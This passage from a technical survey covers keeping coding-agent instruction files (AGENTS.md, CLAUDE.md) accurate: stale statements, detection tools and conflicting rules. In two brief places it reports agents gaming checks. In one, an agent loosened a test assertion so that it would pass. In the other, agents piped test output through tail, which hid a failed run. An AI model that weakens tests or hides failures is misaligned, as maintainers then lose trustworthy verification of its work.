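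Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, looked for lasting project knowledge recorded with its rationale. They found it in 10.0% to 26.7% of repositories with at least one rule file, depending on the group of repositories. Their category is related to Zarzycki's but not the same. By either measure, most projects leave little information for later maintainers.

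### Text from generators, tools and other projects

Some lines in instruction files were not written by anyone on the project. Zarzycki found that 33.1% of instruction sets either contained a trace of outside text or were first added in a commit with an AI marker. These signs don't prove who wrote a particular sentence, but they suggest where to look for its source.

The most common sign of a file's origin is the signature of an `/init` command, which has the harness write a first version of the file. It appeared in 948 sets (15.8%), and 692 of these still had Claude Code's standard opening line. Codex leaves only a recognisable set of headings, found in 146 sets, and other tools leave no signature, so the 15.8% mostly reflects Claude Code. Signatures were less common in the most popular projects. Projects edited files with a signature about as often as those without one (82.4% and 81.7%).

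A generated description records what the tool found on the day it ran, so a maintainer can tell from the creation date how old the information is. A generated rule is harder to deal with, because perhaps nobody on the project ever decided on it. When asked, the developer who ran the command may say only that the line was already there.

In 93 sets (1.6%), a framework or tool had inserted its own block of text. In 44 of them, the development server of Next.js, a website framework, had added a warning that the framework's interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. The tool's maker knows best whether such a block is correct. Another 3.4% of sets shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, and 32 sets contained the same behavioural guidelines for coding agents. A maintainer has to ask whether the project ever had the problem that a copied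 rule addresses.

### What requirements engineers found about obsolete requirements

Specifications went stale in much the same way long before coding agents existed. Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda (2012), in *Obsolete software requirements*, report a 15-question online survey of practitioners from April 2011. They sent about 1,700 invitations through personal contacts, professional networks, mailing lists and companies, and received 219 complete responses from 45 countries. About a quarter of the respondents were requirements engineers, analysts or coordinators, and more than half worked for companies with over 500 employees.

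They used the answers to define an obsolete requirement as one that is no longer needed for the current or any future release and has little or no business value for customers or users. The requirement may or may not already be part of the software.

| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| How serious are obsolete requirements? | Serious or "somehow serious" 84.3%, very serious 6%, trivial 10% |
| How do you find them? | By hand, over 50% of answers; with some automation, under 10%; never found or never looked for, 11% |
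| What do you do with them? | Keep them with the status "obsolete", over 60% of answers; move them to a separate section, 22%; delete them, 9% |
| Does your process take them into account? | No 73.6%, yes 26.4% |

Of the 57 people whose process covered obsolete requirements, 19 mentioned reviewing the requirements, which was the most common method.

The survey measures the opinions of volunteers. It shows that many practitioners saw a problem and had no routine for it, but not how many requirements were obsolete. It also gives little evidence that having a process helps. About half of the 21 people who called the problem trivial had one, compared with 26.4% of all respondents. Wnuk and colleagues take this as a sign that processes reduce the harm, but the group is small. Among the 13 people who found the problem very serious, 69.2% had no process, slightly below the 73.6% of all respondents,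 so the figures don't support the paper's suggestion that lacking a process could explain their view.

Respondents thought that misunderstood, inconsistent and ambiguous requirements were most likely to become obsolete, and those based on standards and laws least likely. This gives a maintainer some reason to be careful with a rule that may have a legal basis, such as `tally`'s caching rule.

### Where the comparison with instruction files fails

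An obsolete requirement is a wish that no longer applies, so its nearest equivalent in an instruction file is a rule that is no longer needed. A stale description is a different problem, though one respondent came closer to it by defining an obsolete requirement as one that "evolved in concept but not in documentation". Requirements documents and instruction files both fill up because people add entries for immediate reasons, while removing them is rarely anyone's job.

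Their small size should make instruction files easier to manage. Respondents rated the likelihood of harm from obsolete requirements at 2.17 out of 5 for projects with about ten requirements, 2.70 for about a hundred and 3.73 for more than ten thousand. An instruction set with 57 statements falls between the first two sizes. The people who wrote the rules are also easier to reach, since the author of an instruction file is often a colleague. Respondents expected more trouble in outsourced projects than in those built for a particular customer, and Wnuk and colleagues suggest that distance from customers and users is one reason.

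But the ratings are based on human readers. A developer can ask about an odd requirement before writing code, whereas a coding agent receives the instruction file in every session and may act on an obsolete line whenever it is relevant, often without anyone noticing. One bad line in a short file can therefore do more damage than the survey's ratings for small projects suggest.

The remedy respondents favoured most, labelling obsolete entries and keeping them for reference, also works badly in instruction files. People can filter these entries out of view in a requirements database, but the model receives both the obsolete rule and its label every time. Even people have trouble ignoring obsolete requirements that stay visible, which distorted their effort estimates in experiments. Git already keeps every deleted line, so a maintainer can remove a rule from the file without losing the record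 of it.

### Sorting the `tally` file

The sources in this table come from the file's edit history.

| Line | Type | Source | Who or what can confirm it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adds up expenses in several currencies | Description | Ana, 17 March 2026, with a change to `tally/rates.py` | The code | Run the program on files in two currencies |
| 2. Run `pytest tally/tests` | Command containing a description | Ana, 20 November 2025 | The code, for the path | Run the command |
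| 3. Add a test with every change | Rule | Ana, 9 June 2026, no reason given | Ana and the other maintainers | Ask; recent commits show only whether people comply |
| 4. Use `print()` | Probably a command containing a description | Ana, 20 November 2025 | The code, once Ana confirms what she meant | Read the July commit that brought in `logging` |
| 5. Format with Black | Rule | Ben, 3 February 2026 | The maintainers together | `black --check .` shows only whether the code complies |
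| 6. Never cache exchange rates | Rule | Chen, 22 April 2026, with a change to `tally/rates.py`; reason forgotten | Possibly whoever manages the supplier's contract | Read the contract and the April commit |
| 7. Do not edit `tests/` | Rule | Ben, 30 August 2026, no reason given | Ben and the other maintainers | Ask what happened in late August |
| 8. Write readable code | Rule, too vague to check | Ana, 20 November 2025 | Ana | None in the repository |

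Checking lines 1, 2 and 4 takes a few minutes and turns up both stale statements. The other five lines need discussion. Ana and Ben should discuss lines 3 and 7 together, since an agent can't obey both. They should also decide on line 5 jointly, because `black --check .` can't show whether the team wants Black or the YAPF named in CLAUDE.md.

Chen typed the rule on line 6, but if it comes from the supplier's terms, Chen's agreement isn't enough to delete it. The owner column should therefore name whoever can withdraw the rule, which `git blame` can't show.

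The answers are worth writing down straight away, either in the commit message or in a reason comment, a note beside the rule for whoever maintains the file. If Ben confirms that he added line 7 after an agent weakened a test, the note could read: "Ben, August 2026. An agent loosened the check on totals in `tests/test_rates.py` so that it would pass. Review this rule once a person has to approve changes to tests." From the last sentence, the next maintainer knows to check whether the repository requires that approval, which they could not learn from the rule alone.

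## Finding statements that no longer match the code

Once a maintainer has picked out the descriptions in an instruction file, a script can check some of them by looking up the names they contain, such as folders, functions and commands, in the repository. This quickly finds references to things that no longer exist. But a line can also go stale while everything it names still exists, as `tally`'s `print()` rule did. Finding those lines takes slower methods, which still miss many of them.

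### From code comments to instruction files

Researchers first studied this problem in code comments. In 2007, Fluri, Würsch and Gall examined whether developers change comments along with the code beside them. iComment, a tool from the same year, looked for comments that contradicted the code. In 2012, @tComment did the same for Java comments about null values and exceptions.

DOCER looks for outdated references to code elements in documents that are separate from the code. Tan, Wagner and Treude ran it on the README files and wiki pages of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects (*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, 2022). Of the 918 projects they could assess, 28.9% had at least one reference to something no longer in the code. Those references had been out of date for 4.7 years on average.

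*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) then applied DOCER to instruction files. "Context rot" is the paper's name for the gradual divergence between an instruction file and the project it describes.

### The DOCER procedure

Treude and Baltes ran the check in four steps.

1. **Extract candidate names.** A list of search patterns picks out text in the current instruction file that looks like code, such as anything in backticks or a name like `HttpClient`.
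2. **Look at the first commit.** The script searches for each candidate in the source code as it stood when a developer first committed the instruction file. It skips READMEs and other instruction files, because a name in another document is no evidence that the code has it.
3. **Look at the current commit.** The script repeats the search in today's code.
4. **Classify.** A name that was there at first and is now gone is stale. A name that is there now is valid. A name missing both times is noise, often an ordinary word that resembles code, and the script discards it.

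DOCER accepts only exact, case-sensitive matches of whole words. It treats a name as valid if a single match remains, even in a comment.

The choice of starting point in step 2 matters a lot. Tan and colleagues compared today's code with the code at the document's latest update, while Treude and Baltes used the code at its first commit. Suppose a folder disappears in May and someone adds an unrelated rule to the instruction file in June. The June edit becomes the latest update, and because the folder is already missing by then, the original version of DOCER never flags it. That would be a serious weakness for files that people edit often without rereading the older lines.

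Starting from the first commit avoids this problem but misses some stale references. Treude and Baltes note that their method leaves out references from later edits, but it leaves out only those to names that the code didn't yet have at the first commit. Because the candidates come from the current version of the file, the check covers a line added later about a function that existed at the first commit. It will never flag a line about a function written since, even after someone deletes the function.

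### What the 23.0% figure means

Treude and Baltes drew a random sample from 4,420 public repositories with instruction files.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Repositories | 356 |
| Instruction files | 612 |
| Candidate names | 29,454 |
| Names found in the code at the first commit | 18,048 |
| Of these, still in the code | 17,818 (98.73%) |
| Of these, flagged as stale | 230 (1.27%) |
| Repositories with at least one flag | 82 (23.0%) |

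The 82 repositories had a median of one flag and a maximum of 20. One flag was for `runDAGs`, a function that the dagu project had apparently renamed while rewriting its user interface. Another was for a conversion script that the mistral.rs project had removed.

The 23.0% is the share of repositories with at least one flag, and some flags are wrong. One of the researchers inspected 50 flags and judged 32 (64%) genuine, 12 false and 6 ambiguous. The false ones came mostly from patterns that matched common English words. With only 50 cases, the true share of genuine flags could be from about 50% to 76%. If flags in every repository have the same 64% chance of being genuine, between 15% and 23% of repositories have at least one genuine flag.

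A document may still be right after a name it mentions has disappeared from the code. Tan and colleagues reported outdated references to 15 Google projects. Four agreed, four called the report a false positive and seven had not replied. One rejected report concerned a build option that the developers had removed from their code but that users with several versions of Python still needed to set. In an instruction file, a rule such as "Never bring back `old_client`" is correct because `old_client` has gone, but DOCER would flag it.

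The study also misses many stale statements. It can't assess the names of newer code, and it doesn't check conventions, version numbers or explanations of how the parts of a program fit together. It examines each repository at only one point in time, so it leaves out lines that went stale and have since been corrected, which can make a large difference. Tan and colleagues went through the full histories of 800 popular projects and found that 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some time.

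Treude and Baltes treat their 23.0% figure as a sign that the method works, not as a precise measure of prevalence. The method probably misses more stale statements than it wrongly flags, because people keep adding lines about new code and because much of a typical file is text other than names. The share of repositories with *any* stale statement is therefore more likely above 23.0% than below it, but no one has measured it.

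### Searching the whole commit history

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, because they needed real stale lines for an experiment on how agents behave. Their script extracted every path that an instruction file gave as inline code or as a link, searched for it in the repository's current state and entire commit history, and flagged each path that had once existed but no longer did. This check doesn't require choosing a starting point, because it doesn't matter when the path or the line appeared.

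Claude and Codex then each reviewed the flagged lines to check whether the file still presented the path as current guidance. This step can remove false alarms like `old_client`, which a name search cannot recognise. Finally, the researchers inspected the repository and its history for each confirmed line.

For their experiment, they also required that the path had moved, so that the line could be corrected, and that the line asked the agent to do something. Three lines met all the criteria.

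| Project | What the instruction file names | When it moved | Later edits that left the line in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | The test folder `tests/ifds` | 14 July 2026 | 2 |
| cog | The file `python/cog/base_predictor.py` | February 2026 | 13 |
| aghub | The folder `crates/core/src/agents/` | March 2026 | 4 |

The original version of DOCER would have missed all three, because the developers edited each file after the path had stopped existing. In aghub, a second instruction file already gave the new location, so comparing the two files would also have exposed the error.

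Mehtiyev and colleagues used the search only to find cases and don't report how often it was wrong. It covers only paths, so it would miss a renamed function. But it has a practical advantage for maintainers over comparing two snapshots, because the history also contains the commit that moved the path, and that commit usually shows how to correct the line.

### How long stale lines survive

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* traces lines that went stale in two large, busy projects. One is Supabase, a database platform whose dashboard, Supabase Studio, uses React, a library for building web interfaces. On 30 March 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude added a note to one of its skill files. The wording survives in a copy of the file, BrowserAct's *supabase supabase vercel composition patterns*: "Supabase Studio currently uses React 18 — skip these patterns in Studio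 code." The developers later moved the dashboard to React 19, but for 13 days the note still directed agents away from patterns they could now use.

The other project is OpenAI's Codex CLI. One of its AGENTS.md files had an instruction for agents to keep a document up to date. The developers deleted the document, but the instruction stayed for another 24 days.

A search for names would have caught the Codex line, which named a document that no longer existed, but it would have missed the Supabase line, because only the React version had changed.

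Somebody noticed and corrected the lines in both examples, after 13 and 24 days. Lines that nobody has noticed can stay wrong for much longer. The one in cog had been wrong for over four months when Mehtiyev and colleagues found it. READMEs show the same pattern. About 55% of the outdated references that popular projects eventually fixed were still there after a month, while the ones they hadn't fixed were years old.

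### Stale lines whose names still exist

Each kind of description that a name search can't assess needs a check of its own.

| What changed | Example | Why a name search passes it | What can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | React 18 became React 19 | The code still uses React | Compare the line with the dependency manifest |
| Procedure | Adding a module now takes an extra step | Every file in the old steps exists | Follow the steps in a scratch copy |
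| Convention | `logging` replaced `print()` for progress messages | The code still calls `print()` elsewhere | Compare the line with recent code |
| Architecture | A calculation moved to a new subsystem | The old subsystem is still there | Reread sections whose source files have changed |

A maintainer can copy each build or test command from the file and run it. It is safest to do this in a throwaway copy of the project, since a command might deploy something or delete data. The maintainer should check the command's exit status, the number by which a program reports success or failure, and should not pass the output through another program. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents shortened the output of pyflow's test command with `tail`. The command had found no tests and failed, but the shell reported success because `tail` had succeeded.

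A script can compare the versions named in an instruction file with those in the project's dependency manifest, the file that lists the packages it needs (`package.json` in JavaScript). Supabase's manifest would have shown the move to React 19 on the day it happened. However, the script has to flag only the mismatches that matter. An instruction file might mention React 18 only to explain why an old workaround exists, and that sentence would still be true.

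**Tracking changed files.** *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project where each subsystem has a written specification for agents. When a session starts, a script reads the recent commits and warns the agent if source files changed but their specification didn't. This guards against errors like one in the project's combat code. The combat specification still described character statistics that the developers had moved to a new system, and an agent wired damage calculations through the old one. The code looked correct, and the error only showed up in testing. The warnings narrow down what to reread, but a flagged specification may still be accurate, since most code changes leave descriptions true.

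**Turning a statement into a test.** *CASCADE* (2026) has a language model write tests from documentation and then runs them against the code. A failed test suggests a mismatch, but the model may also have misread the documentation, so a second phase checks that the test and the text agree. The method suits precise statements about behaviour, such as that a program stores amounts in whole cents.

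**Asking a model about one statement.** The instructions for *ctx check* tell a model to go through a file claim by claim. To check a claim that there are seven modules, the model counts them. It then labels each claim valid, stale, broken or unverifiable. The CASCADE paper warns that a model's plain verdicts are volatile, so it's better to ask for evidence. *DocPrism* (2025) provides evidence the developer can check by highlighting the conflicting fragments of documentation and code and explaining the conflict.

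Some descriptions can't be checked against the repository. Shanto and colleagues include contacts among the details to verify, but the code won't show whether a person named in a file has left the company.

### Tools released in 2026

Several small programs now run the simpler checks on instruction files. According to its PyPI page, *agentslint* looks for missing paths, broken links, undeclared development tools and commands whose target doesn't exist, such as one that calls a script `package.json` no longer defines. It never runs the commands, so it can confirm that a test script exists but not that it works. *Built a small CLI to detect AGENTS.md drift* describes a tool with similar checks. Neither tool uses a language model.

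These programs look only at the current version of the repository, so they can catch a path that never existed, such as a typo or one invented by the agent that generated the file, whereas DOCER discards such names as noise. But they can also flag correct lines that name things not in the repository, such as a folder that the build creates or a file that the agent is supposed to add.

Glama's *prumo* page describes a tool that also uses Git history. It can rewrite a path automatically if Git recorded a rename, but it doesn't apply its less certain suggestions. The tool also produces a separate report of sections that cite files changed since the section was last written, with the most heavily changed files first.

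Tan, Wagner and Treude released DOCER as an automatic GitHub check for pull requests in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023). Change logs caused some of its false alarms, because they name deleted functions on purpose. Developers can list such names in a `.DOCER_exclude` file so that the tool ignores them. DOCER reads READMEs and wikis, so a project would have to adapt it for AGENTS.md.

### Measured error rates

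A check's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of all stale statements that it finds. Recall is much harder to measure because someone first has to identify all the stale statements.

In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built test cases from 49 skills. Some cases contain a change that makes the skill wrong, such as a renamed setting. Another 599 contain no such change, although many differ in a value or in formatting. Simple text comparison found 30% of the harmful changes. Checking every web address and version number also found 30%, but raised false alarms in 40% of the harmless cases.

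The paper's tool, SkillGuard, first has a language model decide what each value is for. A version number in a list of required packages has to be right for the skill to work, while the same number in a comment doesn't. SkillGuard then checks only the values the skill depends on. It raised no false alarms in the 599 harmless cases, and its recall ranged from 24% to 76% depending on the model.

Those tests gave SkillGuard a list of known changes to match against, which a maintainer doesn't have. Fan and colleagues therefore also ran it on the 49 skills as they stood, using only live sources such as package registries. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 that had gone stale. It was best at web addresses and version numbers, and weaker on changed settings and data formats. Its output also helped with repairs. A model fixed a stale skill in one round 10% of the time when told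 only that it was stale, and 78% of the time when given the exact assumption that had failed.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tested a method closer to what most maintainers would try, asking an agent to audit the documentation. The test used a personal repository of notes and scripts that three agent tools edited daily. In mid-October 2026 the repository contained 47 known stale statements, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 more errors in a copy. Three Claude models each audited the copy three times.

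Sonnet 5.5 found the most real stale statements, with an average of 50% per run and 64% across its three runs combined. Opus 5.5 averaged 41%, possibly because it handed the file reading to Haiku helpers, and Haiku 5.5 averaged 26%. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements. There were only eight false alarms across all the runs.

The planted errors show what a model is good at.

| Planted error | Found, over nine runs |
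|---|---|
| Wrong schedule for an automatic job | 27 of 27 |
| Renamed identifier | 25 of 27 |
| Path that doesn't exist | 43 of 54 |
| Altered rule | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong count of items | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 6 of 18 |
| Outdated deadline | 3 of 9 |

The audits did well when two current files disagreed, but they found only two of the five real stale statements that required the Git history to detect. The repository's owner ran the study, which covered no other repositories. The recall figures are probably too high because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 statements.

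| Check | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name search from the first commit (Treude and Baltes) | 50 flags from instruction files | 64% | Not measured |
| SkillGuard with live sources (Fan and colleagues) | 49 skills | 86% | 55% |
| Agent audit with Sonnet 5.5 (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi) | One repository | At least 93% | 50% in one run, 64% in three |

The rows come from different material, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that a model is usually right when it flags a line, but that a report with no flags is weak evidence that the file is up to date. It also makes sense to check paths with a script, because the models missed a fifth of the planted dead paths and a directory lookup would have found all of them with very little computation. The model can then be used for descriptions of behaviour, which a script can't check and where the maintainer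 should review the model's answers most carefully.

### Checking the `tally` file

These commands check the path in line 2 and the function in line 4. `<first>` stands for the commit that created AGENTS.md.

```
# Did the folder exist at the start, and does it exist now?
git ls-tree -d --name-only <first> tally/tests
git ls-tree -d --name-only HEAD tally/tests

# Which commit last changed anything in it?
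git log -1 --format='%h %as %s' -- tally/tests

# How many lines of code contain the word "print", then and now?
git grep -w print <first> -- tally | wc -l
git grep -w print HEAD -- tally | wc -l
```

The first command prints the folder's name and the second prints nothing, so the folder no longer exists. The third finds the 12 May commit that moved the tests. The last two print 21 and 5. The result for each name depends on the starting point.

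| Name | 20 November 2025 (first commit) | 30 August 2026 (latest edit) | Now | Verdict from the first commit | Verdict from the latest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tally/tests` | Present | Absent | Absent | Stale | Noise |
| `print` | Present | Present | Present | Valid | Valid |
| `tests/` | Absent | Present | Present | Not assessed | Valid |

Only the first-commit comparison finds the stale path in line 2. It can't assess `tests/` in lines 3 and 7, because that folder didn't exist in November 2025. If the maintainers moved the tests again, the comparison would miss both lines, but a search of the whole history would flag them.

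Running the command in line 2 gives the expected error. Line 1 passes its check because the program correctly adds up two files in different currencies.

Line 4 passes both searches because five lines of code still contain `print`. To test the line properly, the maintainer asks a model to list every place where `tally` reports progress, with the file, line number and function called. The model lists 20 places, of which 18 use `logging` and two use `print()`. The other three `print()` calls write out the final totals, which aren't progress messages.

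According to `git blame`, the two exceptions date from September, after the July switch to `logging`, and both commits list Claude as co-author. Claude was most likely following line 4 when it wrote them. Unless Ana had another reason for the line, it is stale, and both the line and the two calls need changing.

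## Finding rules that conflict with each other

A maintainer has to compare rules with each other to find conflicts, because checking the rules against the code shows only whether people follow them.

### Conflicts that depend on the situation

Rules that conflict usually do so only in particular situations. Few people write "always do X" and "never do X" in the same file. In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) studied this weaker kind of conflict, which is common in requirements documents. They call a situation that makes goals conflict a boundary condition.

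In *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016) illustrate goal conflict with a mine pump controller. Its goals are to keep the pump on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. The controller can meet both goals for years, until high water and methane occur together.

Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) restates the formal definition, which has three parts. B is the boundary condition, Dom is the known facts about the setting, and G1 to Gn are the goals.

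```
1.  B, Dom and all the goals together are inconsistent
2.  B, Dom and the goals are consistent if any one goal is left out
3.  B is not simply the statement that some goal fails
```

The second part of the definition requires every goal in the set to contribute to the conflict. The third rules out trivial answers such as "the goals conflict whenever someone breaks one of them". A flat contradiction, such as "always X" with "never X", is a special case.

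Lines 3 and 7 of `tally`'s AGENTS.md conflict when the agent changes the code, which is their boundary condition. Line 3 then requires a new test in `tests/`, but line 7 forbids editing anything there. An agent that only answers a question about the code can obey both lines. If the maintainers dropped either line, an agent could change the code and obey the other.

The conflict also depends on whether adding a test counts as editing `tests/`. If "edit" means only changing existing files, an agent can put its test in a new file and obey both rules. Ben didn't specify in the file which meaning he intended, so an agent may add a test in one session and refuse to in the next.

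### When a conflict can wait

In *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo treat inconsistencies as an inevitable part of building software and defend tolerating some of them. Van Lamsweerde holds that developers must eventually resolve conflicts, but that a conflict can be useful for a while because it draws out more information. For example, lines 3 and 7 show that Ana worries about untested changes and Ben about agents tampering with tests. A maintainer who quietly deleted one line would lose that information.

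How soon a conflict in an instruction file needs fixing depends mostly on how often the boundary condition arises and what happens when it does. Nearly every task in `tally` changes code, so lines 3 and 7 clash almost daily, and Ana and Ben should resolve the conflict this week. Two rules that clash only when someone adds a new currency could wait until someone plans to add one. A rare conflict can still be urgent, as with the mine pump, where the wrong choice could cause an explosion.

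If the maintainers leave a conflict in place for now, they should at least give the agent an interim rule, such as "ask before adding or changing tests".

### Where conflicts occur

The most visible conflicts are between two lines of one file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the inkline project. The file's component guidelines put components in `packages/ui/components`, while its steps for creating a component put them in `packages/components`.

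Other conflicts are between files, and which of them an agent encounters depends on what it loads.

| Location of the two rules | Example | Who encounters the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One file | inkline's two component folders | Every agent that loads the file |
| Two formats | Prettier in AGENTS.md, Biome in CLAUDE.md | Possibly no single agent, but the developers see inconsistent results |
| Root file and nested file | "Run `pytest`" at the root, "Run `npm test`" in `web/` | An agent that has loaded both files |
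| User's own file and project file | "Write tests only when I ask" in Chen's file, "Add a test with every change" in the project's | Only agents on Chen's machine |

The formatter example comes from Dawarich, a location-tracking application with about 10,600 stars on GitHub, which has both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md at its root. According to Shanto and colleagues, AGENTS.md contains an instruction to check JavaScript formatting with `npx prettier --check app/javascript`, while CLAUDE.md requires `npx @biomejs/biome check --write`. By default, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. If Prettier and Biome format a line differently, Claude Code can leave it in a form that fails the check Codex runs later. The two files also organise their commands for the same kinds of tests differently, which may be harmless.

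A difference between a root file and a nested one is often deliberate. The web interface of a Python project may well need its own test command, which the nested file provides. The difference becomes a problem when the root rule is worded to cover everything, as in "Always run `pytest` before finishing", because the agent then has to decide whether the nested rule replaces that one or adds to it.

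Conflicts with a user's personal instruction file are hard for a team to find because the file isn't in the repository. If an agent skips tests for only one developer, that developer's personal file is a good place to look. A project's rules can also conflict with the harness's built-in prompt. For instance, some projects forbid the co-author line that Claude Code is prompted to add to commits.

### How common conflicts are

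dos Santos and colleagues treat conflicting instructions as one of six "configuration smells". A smell, in programming, is a sign of a likely problem. They collected the six from 14 online articles with advice on writing these files, and then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 of the most popular GitHub projects as of January 2026. A small Gemini model looked for four of the smells, with a separate prompt for each, and one of the researchers reviewed what it flagged. Simple counts identified the other two.

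| Smell | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint Leakage | Rules that a formatter or similar tool already enforces | 62 | 58 |
| Context Bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | Counted, not reviewed |
| Skill Leakage | Instructions for rare tasks, which belong in a skill file | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting Instructions | Instructions that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
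| Init Fossilization | A generated file that nobody revised, taken to be any file with one commit | 24 | Counted, not reviewed |
| Blind References | Pointers to other documents with no word on what they are for | 16 | 14 |

The model was less accurate at flagging conflicts than any other smell, and only 57% of its conflict flags were correct. The 16 files confirmed to contain conflicts are probably an undercount, because the reviewer checked only what the model had flagged.

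Developers seem to rarely discuss these conflicts. Of 383 pull requests that changed the 100 files, 17 contained a substantive discussion of the instruction file, and only two of those discussions concerned a smell. One was about a file's length and the other about instructions for rare tasks.

Longer files were much more likely to contain conflicts. By the paper's figures, 13 of the 42 files with at least 200 lines had a confirmed conflict (31%), compared with 3 of the 58 shorter files (5%). The paper also reports that a file with both conflicts and Skill Leakage has an 83% chance of Context Bloat, but this is based on only about six files.

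Shanto and colleagues looked for disagreement between instruction file formats. In their sample, 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files had more than one format. They matched sections on the same subject in different formats of the same repository, drew 386 of these pairs at random, and had two people label each one.

| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
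| Different but compatible information | 198 | 51.3% |
| Divergent: an agent would act differently depending on the file | 62 | 16.1% |
| Contradictory: an agent could not follow both | 0 | 0% |

"Divergent" has a broader meaning here than in requirements engineering. Two files count as divergent if one contains the command `npm install` and the other contains `pnpm install`, even though an agent could run both.

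Some of the 62 pairs that give different guidance may not be faults, because they may cover different parts of the project. Of all 386 pairs, 193 concerned different directories or components, 186 had the same scope, and 7 were unclear. If different guidance is equally common in the first two groups, only about 30 of the 62 pairs differ on the same part of the project.

dos Santos and colleagues found contradictions in 16 of 100 files, while Shanto and colleagues found none in 386 pairs, but the two studies looked in different places. The first had a model read each file as a whole, so it could compare any two lines. The second compared only sections on the same subject in different files. It would have missed the conflict between lines 3 and 7 of `tally`'s AGENTS.md, because both are in the same file. Even across two files, it could miss a conflict if one file bans editing `tests/` in its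 list of prohibitions and the other puts its test requirement in its testing section.

Matching sections by title would work poorly. Where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md coexist, they cover nearly the same subjects, with a median overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the median overlap between their headings is only 0.27. Someone who edits "Running tests" in one file may not notice that "Test commands" in the other needs the same edit.

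### Counting the pairs

Long files have more conflicts partly because the number of rule pairs grows much faster than the number of rules. A file with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Rules | Pairs | Time at ten seconds a pair | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 5 minutes | 56 |
| 39 | 741 | 2 hours | 9,139 |
| 131 | 8,515 | 24 hours | 366,145 |

The last column matters because three rules can conflict even when every two of them are compatible. Suppose `tally` had these rules:

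- Run the tests without network access.
- Test with real exchange rates.
- Never cache exchange rates between runs (line 6).

Three rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Suppose an instruction file says that tests must not use the network, must use real data, and must not use saved copies of data. A test that needs an exchange rate can't obey all three. Without the first rule, it could download the rate. Without the second, it could use a made-up rate, and without the third, it could read a saved copy. Someone comparing two rules at a time would not notice the conflict.

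To find conflicts, a maintainer can sort the rules by subject and compare only those on the same subject. This works because most pairs of rules never apply to the same work. For example, a rule about commit messages can't conflict with one about database columns.

A file with 39 rules has 741 pairs that could conflict, but grouping the rules by subject reduces the number to check. Suppose 35 of the rules fall into five subjects of seven rules each, and the other four apply to everything. Each subject has 21 pairs, which makes 105 in total. The four general rules add 146 more, 6 among themselves and 140 with the other 35 rules, so there are 251 pairs to check. If each of the four belonged to a different subject instead, there would be only 133. Broad rules such as "always ask before changing anything" take more work to check because they can conflict with any other rule.

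Checking for conflicts takes the least work when someone adds a rule. Adding a rule to a file of 39 creates 39 new pairs to check, and filtering them by subject leaves perhaps ten.

### Comparing a prompt block by block

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) applied this kind of filter to a 1,490-line version of Claude Code's built-in prompt. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each with its subject and its type, such as a requirement, a prohibition or plain information. Mason then ran five checks for problems between blocks, including a requirement that conflicts with a prohibition, two blocks that overlap in what they cover, and identical text in two places.

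Applying every check to every combination of blocks would take about 15,680 evaluations. Keeping only blocks with overlapping subjects and suitable types cut the number to between 100 and 200. The analysis found 21 problems.

- Four were direct contradictions. The prompt told the model to "ALWAYS" use TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list, but the instructions for commits and pull requests told it never to use that tool.
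- In 13 cases, the prompt repeated a rule in two or three places with slightly different wording.
- Two concerned unclear priority.
- Two were hidden dependencies between sections. For example, planning mode limited the tools for editing files, while another section forbade using shell commands instead.

The TodoWrite rules have a clear boundary condition: the agent is making a commit or a pull request. The 13 repetitions didn't conflict yet, but they could as soon as someone edited one copy and not the others.

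Mason estimates that a program without a language model could detect 20 of the 21 problems by checking subjects and types. This figure is optimistic for a maintainer because it assumes that the blocks and problems are already labelled, which Mason did by hand. A detector would also be measured against these same 21 problems, so they don't show how many conflicts the method misses.

The filter by subject is safer, because a filter that looks only for a requirement paired with a prohibition would also miss common conflicts in instruction files. For example, "Format with Black" and "Format with YAPF" are both requirements, as are inkline's two instructions about where components go.

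Mason also had ten models, one after another, read the prompt and note anything interesting. The models produced 116 findings, but nobody recorded which were correct, so the method's error rate is unknown.

### Requiring a concrete situation

A model asked to find conflicting rules tends to report any two that seem to be in tension. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reduced these false alarms by making the model describe a specific situation in which both rules apply. The paper tested this on the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

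The method, VeriSpec, has three stages.

1. **Extract the rules.** Each rule gets a condition for when it applies, the behaviour it requires, its level of authority, and any examples or exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its meaning. The Model Spec yielded 405 rules.
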